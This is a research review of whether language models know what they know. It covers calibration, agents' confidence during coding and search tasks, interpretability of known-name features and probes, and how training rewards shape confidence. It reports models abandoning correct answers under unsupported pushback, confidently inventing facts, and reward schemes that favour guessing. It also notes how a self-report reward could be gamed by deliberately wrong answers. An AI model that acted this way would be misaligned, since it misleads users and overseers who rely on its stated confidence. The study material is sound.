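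Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more by becoming more selective. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. For example, suppose a model ranks tasks moderately well but accepts them all. If it raises its threshold until it accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, its profit rises from zero to 20 cents per contract, even though its ranking of the tasks is unchanged.

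Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions made sense given the estimates. They found that each model nearly always accepted contracts above a certain stated probability and declined those below it. At that threshold p_T, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Here w is the model's profit so far and u(w) is the value it places on that profit. If the threshold at w = 0 is 0.6, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar counts one and a half times as much as winning one. All the models were averse to risk in this way, and their decisions were roughly rational, but they lost money because their estimates were too high.

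This is weaker evidence of a stable inner confidence than it may seem, because the model wrote its decision directly after its probability, in the same response, and could have kept the two consistent by reading what it had written. The selection of tasks also limits what the experiment shows about self-knowledge. The original models either all solved a task or all failed it, so a model could do well by recognising tasks that are hard for language models in general.

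### Before and after answering

Newer models have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a confidence percentage before they answered each question and again afterwards, with their answer shown. The questions were trivia from TriviaQA, mathematics problems from an online forum, and logic riddles. The table gives AUROC.

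| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Sonnet 4.6, before | Sonnet 4.6, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Discrimination usually improved after the model answered, but most of the differences are within the margin of error. The large exception is Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, where discrimination rose from chance to 0.79. On logic, its discrimination seemed to get worse after answering, and its ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.47. Kale limited responses to 450 tokens, which is short for a hard mathematics problem, so some of the gain on mathematics may have come from the model detecting that its answer was unfinished.

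Kale also tested whether self-knowledge carries over to Marathi, an Indian language with much less text online than English. Translating the questions changed calibration only slightly. But on 201 new questions about local events in the region, GPT-5.4's ECE before answering was 0.42, compared with 0.20 on English trivia, and its AUROC was 0.52. Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.38. The models seem to be worst at recognising gaps in their knowledge on topics where they have the most gaps, although Kale notes that the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways.

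The models' confidence also varied with the kind of mistake. In a sample of 200 wrong responses, they were most confident about those containing invented facts, with an average of 84% before answering and 76% after. They were least confident about answers that were wrong because of faulty reasoning.

### Confidence during long tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands or searching the web. A warning that an agent's approach will fail is most useful to the user before the agent has spent hours on it.

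In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software projects. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task. They estimated their probability of success after each call and again after submitting their solution.

All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. For four of the ten, AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call. In the Sonnet models, it rose early in the task and then fell below its starting value, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and their confidence on tasks they went on to fail slowly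 caught up. The four reasoning setups, including o1 and GPT-5.1, did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be a flawed measure of success. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed one of these bugs and was confident in its fix would be counted as overconfident, so the known flaws could account for up to 16 percentage points of the gap between confidence and success. They can't explain why confidence rose during a task, since the task's outcome is the same at every step.

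Kaddour and colleagues used a newer and harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model attempted each of 100 tasks, and other copies estimated the chance of success. One of these could read only the task and the existing code. Another reviewed the finished solution, and a third did the same but was told to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
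| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Best Brier score of the three | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score for always giving the actual success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The last row is calculated from the success rates, since always predicting a success rate p gives a Brier score of p(1 − p). All three models did worse than this constant guess, although nobody would know the right constant without past results. Estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the solution did, but with only 100 tasks none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises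 the reviewer's confidence. In one case where the solution failed, a copy of the model that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, while a copy that had seen the solution estimated 82%.

Looking for bugs improved calibration for all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration improved only because its estimates fell by the same amount for good and bad solutions. Rescaling its original estimates, which adds no information, reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after looking for bugs.

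Estimates made partway through a task fell as the work went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its real success rate. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 because it gave lower estimates for successes and failures alike. Barkan and colleagues instead saw confidence rise in Sonnet models. A likely reason for the difference is that Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to look for signs of trouble in the unfinished work, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work. The two teams also used different models and tasks.

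Confidence can be much more informative at the end of a web search. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answer hard research questions and state their confidence at every step. At the final step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with about 0.70 for the best measure based on token probabilities. For two of the models, the researchers also measured how well the answers from eight complete runs agreed. The better measures of agreement reached about 0.82, close to the 0.84 for those models' stated confidence in a single run.

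Halfway through a run, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Li and colleagues attribute this to the agents' frequent changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one such change. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches that it later abandoned, then jumped to 85% when it found the right person's page.

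Confidence predicted the outcome better after an agent's last change of direction than before it. But the last change also tends to come late, when the agent has more evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing direction. A simpler explanation for the contrast with coding may be that a search agent can often confirm that a person fits every clue, while a coding agent can't see the hidden tests that will decide whether a bug fix passes.

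Differences in run length can make an agent seem better at predicting failure than it is. Failed runs are often longer than successful ones. If an agent's confidence tends to fall with each step, failed runs contribute more low estimates, and pooling the estimates from all steps gives a good AUROC even if the agent can't tell in advance which tasks it will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model doing household tasks in a text-based game. The model's pooled AUROC was 0.78, but before its first action its confidence was exactly 0.50 for every task. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different tasks at the same step.

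### Whether a model knows itself or just knows what is hard

A model could predict its successes reasonably well just by recognising which questions language models tend to get wrong, without knowing anything specific to itself. To test whether models have more self-knowledge than this, Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models to answer yes or no to whether they could solve each question in six benchmarks. They looked at questions where one model answered yes and another answered no. If the answers reflected self-knowledge, the model that answered yes should have done better on those questions.

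Differences in confidence between models rarely matched differences in their performance more than chance would suggest. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the average for general-knowledge questions was 0.04. Even that small agreement disappeared when the researchers compared only models with similar overall accuracy. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was difficult and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

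Mathematics was an apparent exception, though the advantage of models trained to reason appeared only in comparisons with models that had no such training. Moran and Whiting read the responses and found that the trained models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, were often solving it and then reporting how it had gone. This is a sensible way to estimate one's chances, but it takes about as much work as attempting the problem, and it measures confidence after the attempt instead of before.

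The average judgment of all 20 models usually predicted a model's success better than that model's own judgment. On mathematics, GPT-4o's own judgments over 20 samples had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the group average. The group includes stronger models, which may simply be better at judging difficulty. Yes-or-no answers also hide fine differences in confidence, so a model might have some self-knowledge that this test can't detect. A simple classifier that counted features such as hedging words in the models' reasoning about their confidence predicted success better than the models' own judgments on three of the six benchmarks. Unlike the models, the classifier had been trained on actual results, but its performance does show that the text contained information missing from the judgments, and the network's activations may contain more.

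*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions of behaviour, such as whether a model will flatter a user. Leading models' predictions fit the behaviour of smaller models about as well as they fit the leading models' own behaviour. These results suggest that much of the AUROC in the earlier experiments comes from general knowledge of what language models can do. This knowledge is useful for deciding whether to give a task to a model, but less useful for deciding which of several models should get it.

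### Comparison with people

People are often overconfident too, so the choice of comparison for the models matters. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 people and two chatbots to predict American football games over part of a season, and then to estimate how many of their predictions would be right.

| | Correct | Estimated correct | Average error of the estimate |
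| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Google Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

People were accurate on average because overconfident and underconfident people cancelled each other out, but individuals were further off than ChatGPT. The chatbots made only nine or ten weekly sets of predictions each, and both are now very old. Football games are also an unusual test because nobody can know the outcome beforehand.

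According to Barkan and colleagues' summary, models discriminated about as well as people or better in trivia and picture-interpretation tasks from the same research. Unlike people, the chatbots struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing their own performance, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026). The contract experiment suggests that this weakness varies between models, since some Claude models became more cautious after failures. Nobody has yet run the coding experiments with human programmers, which would be expensive.

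Some researchers call a model "calibrated" when it shows discrimination, meaning that it is right more often when it is more confident. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* calls both its models and its experts calibrated in this sense. A model can meet that standard and still be badly overconfident, as the four-model table above shows.

### Keeping an answer under challenge

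How a model reacts to doubt may also indicate how sure it is. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, with "You are wrong!" Neither reply contains any evidence about the question.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers dropped after "Are you sure?" | Right answers dropped after "You are wrong!" |
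| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers after a mild question, but fewer than a quarter after a flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse pattern. If both challenges measured the same confidence, the contradiction should have changed more answers in every model. The results look more like learned conversational habits that differ between models. Each challenge led each model to correct only 6 to 18 wrong answers, so GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost far more right answers than they gained from the challenge that affected them most.

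In a third copy of the conversation, Saadat and Nemzer asked the model for its confidence from 1 to 100. They added that number to its score if the answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13,795 points, which they interpret as good calibration. But a model with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would get 13,800 points by stating 100 every time. The score mostly rewards accuracy, and it encourages models to overstate their confidence. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and states confidence x, it gains 0.6x − 0.4x = 0.2x points on average, so it does best by stating 100. Under the Brier score, it would do best by stating 60%.

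The full data are public. Comparing the model's stated confidence in each answer with whether it kept that answer when challenged would show whether models mostly abandon the answers they were least sure of, or abandon confident ones just as easily.

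## The signals inside a model that track what it knows

The confidence percentage a model writes is only a small part of what its network computes. Since 2022, researchers have searched the network's probabilities and activations for better signs of whether its answers will be right.

### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with that answer as a proposed answer and asked it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gave to "(A)".

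With no examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50%. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated, but did less to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this difference grew with model size. But for models of every size, smaller models' answers were easier to judge than larger models' answers.

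P(IK) doesn't require a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network and trained the whole network to predict, from the question alone, whether its answer would be right. They sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". For a predicted probability q, the loss on that question is

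$$L(q) = -20\log q - 10\log(1-q)$$

This is lowest at q = 2/3, the actual success rate.

The researchers trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone and another on the first four tasks in this table. They did not train either version on GSM8K's word problems. The LAMBADA task is to supply the missing last word of a passage.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
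| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The model trained on trivia was surprisingly good at separating the arithmetic questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to almost everything, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Transfer generally improved with model size.

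P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had included no such articles.

The P(IK) results show that a model can learn to predict its own success. Because this training adjusted the whole network, they don't show whether the model already had such an estimate beforehand.

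### Features for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal already present in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

Ferrando and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. These directions, called features, often have a recognisable meaning. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. They looked for features with a large positive or negative difference for all four kinds of name.

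The features that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered versions "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline questions about a famous player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-name direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals.

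The features came from the base model, which had no training in declining questions, so fine-tuning probably connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The additions were about twice the size of the activations, so they don't show how much these features contribute in normal use.

The unknown-name feature affects recall as well as refusal. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too.

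Gemma 2 2B used this signal less when asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name. It leaned towards "yes" for unknown names, and changing the features shifted its answer only a little.

A different feature, in an earlier Gemma chat model, predicted errors on questions the model tried to answer, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active on statements such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It may therefore represent a general idea of something being unknown, which the model also applies to its own knowledge.

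### How a familiar name produces a confident error

In 2025, interpretability researchers traced how a person's name affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chat model, refuses to answer a question. They found that the model declines by default because the chat format alone activates "can't answer" features. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features, while features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays because recognising his name turns off the refusal. It declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, but when the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, it named a sport apparently at random.

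This arrangement fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The traced circuit suggests these steps:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
2. Karpathy's name is familiar, so it activates some of the known-name and known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's name does.
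3. Those features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model starts to answer.
4. The model has to name a paper. It associates Karpathy with deep learning, so a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible continuation.
5. The sentence comes out as fluently as a true one, because nothing after step 3 checks whether the model had the fact.

When the researchers suppressed the known-name and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention. So whether the model answers depends partly on how familiar the name is. A model has usually learned facts about a person whose name is familiar, but not always.

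This account is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### Reading correctness from hidden states

A model's familiarity with names is little help in judging whether a calculation is right. For calculations, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's hidden states (also called activations) as input and are trained to predict, for example, whether an answer is correct.

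In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied probes to the intermediate answers in a reasoning model's chain of thought. The probes identified correct answers with high accuracy and good calibration, sometimes before the model had finished writing them. Using a probe to decide when to stop reasoning cut token use by 24% without reducing performance. The researchers conclude that reasoning models have information about correctness but don't use it. The models' training may be one reason, since a reward based only on the final answer gives no extra credit for stopping early.

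But a probe may only detect clues that are also visible in the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the answer's text did at least as well as probes. Rough grading of answers as right or wrong could also create an apparent signal where none existed.

The same paper describes a task that removes these clues. The model reads an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position. The wrong proposals are the right positions for other paths, so the proposal alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out the steps, a score from the model's output reached 0.54 and a probe of its hidden states reached 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. On short paths, the scores were 0.59 and 0.70. In this task, the hidden states did contain more information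 than the output showed, but only where the model could do part of the calculation.

### What the model states and what the probe finds

Several studies compare a model's internal signals with the confidence it states. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) examined models partway through a computation with corrupted input. A probe detected the corruption accurately, while the stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes this kind of gap as a "readout failure", in which the network contains the information but the confidence number it writes doesn't reflect it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looks for the cause by tracing which activations inflate the stated confidence after the model has answered.

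*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained two linear probes, one that explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence and another that explained 55% of the variation in accuracy. The probes' directions were orthogonal, so moving the activations along the accuracy direction would not change the confidence probe's prediction.

This is weaker evidence of a gap than it may seem. If the probes have weights w_c and w_a, and Σ is the covariance of the activations across questions, the covariance of the two readings is

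$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_c^\top x,\; w_a^\top x) = w_c^\top \Sigma\, w_a$$

The outputs of a confidence probe and an accuracy probe can be strongly correlated even when the probes' directions are orthogonal. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, and one probe read the first while the other read the second. The directions would be orthogonal, but if the two numbers rose and fell together from question to question, confidence would track accuracy perfectly. The model's stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones poorly, which is more direct evidence that confidence and accuracy are weakly linked.

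If stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness, it may be a better guide to what the model will do. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured how well confidence predicted whether a model would decline to answer, and subtracted how well it predicted whether the answer was right:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

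For models without reasoning training, stated confidence predicted whether the model would decline to answer much better than it predicted whether an answer was correct. A calibrated measure based on token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

There may also be less hidden knowledge than the term "readout failure" implies. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) probed a model's activations just before it answered multiple-choice questions. The activations explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% in a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. But they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 for the calibrated measure alone. No additional signal of correctness was found that helped predict when the model declined to answer. In this case, better reporting could not have made the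 model much better at recognising its mistakes, because even the probe could barely detect them.

### Training a model to report what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to strengthen the link between knowledge and report. They asked a model a TriviaQA question in one conversation and, in a separate one, whether it knew the answer. Their measure, from research on human perception, is

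$$d'_{\text{type2}} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" to questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" to questions it gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. The result is 0 when the two rates are equal, however often the model says "yes". The rates in this table follow from the paper's published totals.

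| Model | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before training | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, after training | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |

A simple agreement rate would have ranked the commercial models differently. Gemini 3 Flash's "yes" or "no" matched its result on 90.7% of questions, the highest rate of the three, but always saying "yes" would have matched on 92.7%.

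The training method is an evolution strategy. It makes N copies of the model, adds random noise εᵢ to each copy's weights, and scores each copy on pairs of questions. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{F}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here F̂ᵢ is the copy's score relative to the others, and α sets the size of the step. A copy gets one point for a right answer and one for a "yes" or "no" that matches whether the answer was right. If only the match counted, a model could earn every point by answering everything wrongly on purpose and always saying "no".

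Park and colleagues chose this method because backpropagation can't compute gradients across two separate conversations. This limit doesn't rule out RL in general, though, because a policy gradient only needs a reward for each sampled response.

Training raised d′ in all five open models, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. The smallest Qwen model gives the clearest result, because its accuracy barely changed. After training, it said "yes" just as often to questions it got right, but less than half as often to those it got wrong. The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, which let the model reply "I don't know". With that prompt, the share of questions that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly or declined appropriately rose from 60% to 78%.

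To test whether the model was just recognising familiar topics, the researchers first taught the smallest Qwen model half of the question-and-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a dataset about invented events. They then trained its self-reports on TriviaQA alone. On FictionalQA, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model's self-reports draw on its newly acquired knowledge.

This conclusion has two problems. First, the model had seen half of the questions during fine-tuning, so it could still have used familiarity as a clue. Second, its reports matched its results on only 48.97% of questions after training, down from 53.92%. Its accuracy was 51.09%, so always saying "no" would have matched on 48.91%. If all these figures come from the same questions, a positive d′ is possible only if the model almost never said "yes", so the value of 0.65 depends on very few answers.

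### Knowing itself or knowing the question

Moran and Whiting's comparison of 20 models suggested that predictions of success mostly reflect how hard a question is for models in general. The same could be true of many of these internal signals.

Models represent how difficult a problem is. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) probes for difficulty using scores based on people's success rates for some problems and language models' success rates for others. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares the two measures on the same competition mathematics problems. It used a model's activations before it began to answer to predict how hard people found each problem, and the rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87. Correlations for the model's own success rate were only 0.40 to 0.64, and they fell as the models reasoned more. Part of the gap may be due to noise, since a success rate estimated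 from a limited number of attempts is hard to predict exactly.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions of its own success reflect only how difficult the questions are. They took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data and trained each to predict its own success on trivia. They then compared the predictions on questions that only one of the models had answered correctly.

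| Questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it got right, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. If both models' scores had reflected the same estimate of difficulty, these two differences would have added up to zero. So the scores contain a little information specific to each model.

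A model can learn to predict its own results without privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Models A and B had each trained on a record of their own results, and an outsider with the same record could also have learned, for example, that A is weak on opera. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model to predict the other's results. For A's results, the AUROC was 0.863 whichever model they started from. For B's results, starting from B gave 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846, so only this second comparison suggests that a model has an advantage in predicting itself.

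*Masked by Consensus* (2026) sets out a similar test for probes. It compares two probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, one using the model's own hidden states and the other using those of a different model reading the same question. The second probe can use only public information, such as the question's topic, whereas the first might also detect whether the model has retrieved the answer. The most informative questions are those that only one of the models answers correctly, because on the rest, public information can predict both models' results and hide any private signal.

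This test could still confuse knowledge with familiarity, since a name may appear more often in one model's training data than in the other's. To separate the two, researchers could invent a set of people, teach a model facts about half of them, and mention the other half equally often without those facts. All the names would then be about equally familiar, so a signal that distinguished the two halves would have to depend on the stored facts. The Karpathy error suggests that the known-name features would often fail to distinguish them.

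## What training does to a model's confidence

A model's internal signals of correctness help a user only if its output reflects them, which depends partly on how training scores uncertainty. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a high probability to text that turns out to be wrong, whereas RLVR gives zero reward to both a confident error and an admission of ignorance.

### Why next-token prediction produces calibrated probabilities

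During pretraining, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a certain kind of question appears many times in the training text, and one particular answer follows it 10% of the time. If the model gives that answer a probability q and everything else 1 − q, its average loss has the same form as the one for P(IK):

$$L(q) = -0.1\log q - 0.9\log(1-q)$$

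The loss is 2.08 at q = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.33 at q = 0.1. The loss penalizes overconfidence heavily because a probability close to zero for what actually comes next has a very large negative logarithm.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general version of this argument. Take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Let p̂(T) be the total probability the model gives them and p(T) their real share of the data. Now multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale everything to add up to 1. At s = 1, the loss changes at the rate

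$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \hat{p}(T) - p(T)$$

If the model gives these texts a total probability of 0.8 and their real share is 0.6, the rate is 0.2, so a slightly smaller s would reduce the loss. Training that has reached a minimum should have removed such gaps, if the network is flexible enough to make this simple correction. Having no such gap is a weaker property than having a low ECE, because it concerns only one threshold.

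Calibration in this sense doesn't stop a model from making things up. If a base model has never seen someone's birthday, it may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. The software then picks one, and the answer reads as if the date were known. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing from the text altogether.

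A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but it would then predict ordinary text less well, since people who write about birthdays usually state them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude that a well-trained assistant should be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text. Losing this kind of calibration after pretraining is harmful only if the model also stops indicating which of its answers are doubtful.

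The best-known example of a model losing calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in two plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots compare the probability the model gave each answer to multiple-choice questions with how often that answer was right. The probabilities closely matched the actual frequencies in the pretrained model, but matched them much less closely after RL. This shows that RL can disturb calibration, but because GPT-4's post-training relied on human feedback, the plots don't isolate the effect of checking answers with a program.

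### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

If training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

GRPO turns this difference into a change in behaviour. If eight rollouts in a group of 16 decline to answer, eight guess, and one guess is right, the feature formula gives guessing a net push of +2.07 and declining a net push of −2.07. If all eight guesses are wrong, every reward is zero and the update does nothing. With a 10% success rate, at least one of eight guesses is right 57% of the time. The reward cannot make declining more likely in any group, because "I don't know" never appears in a rewarded rollout. Other forces in training, such as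 a penalty for moving away from the starting model, can slow the shift toward guessing.

The reward does not depend on how sure the model is. *Know What You Know* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between uncertainty and reward. Training can still change how sure the model sounds. If words such as "certainly" are more common in right answers than in wrong ones, the model will learn to use them more often. A model whose confidence is somewhat informative about whether it is right is therefore pushed towards greater confidence in general.

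Benchmarks reinforce the same habit. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair response containing a false statement. A model that always guesses therefore looks better than an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance, and developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores.

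Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Even so, o4-mini's accuracy was slightly higher. When both models' instructions included the scoring rules for wrong answers and declined questions, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so its ordinary score had understated how many questions it could answer correctly.

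The researchers propose stating a penalty for errors in each question's instructions. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, 1 point for a right one and 0 for declining, a guess with a chance p of being right has an average score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Penalty for an error | Chance of success above which guessing pays | Average score at a 10% chance | Average score at an 80% chance |
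| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

### Confidence before and after RLVR

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and report that its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They conclude that RLVR worsens calibration, though their results for the 2024 AIME, which they ran eight times, are more mixed. They measured confidence both from token probabilities and by asking the model for a number. Besides ECE and AUROC, they used positive calibration error (PCE), which is meant to count only overconfidence.

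| Measure on the 2024 AIME | Token probabilities, before → after | Stated confidence, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 27.5% → 42.5% | 25.8% → 40.0% |
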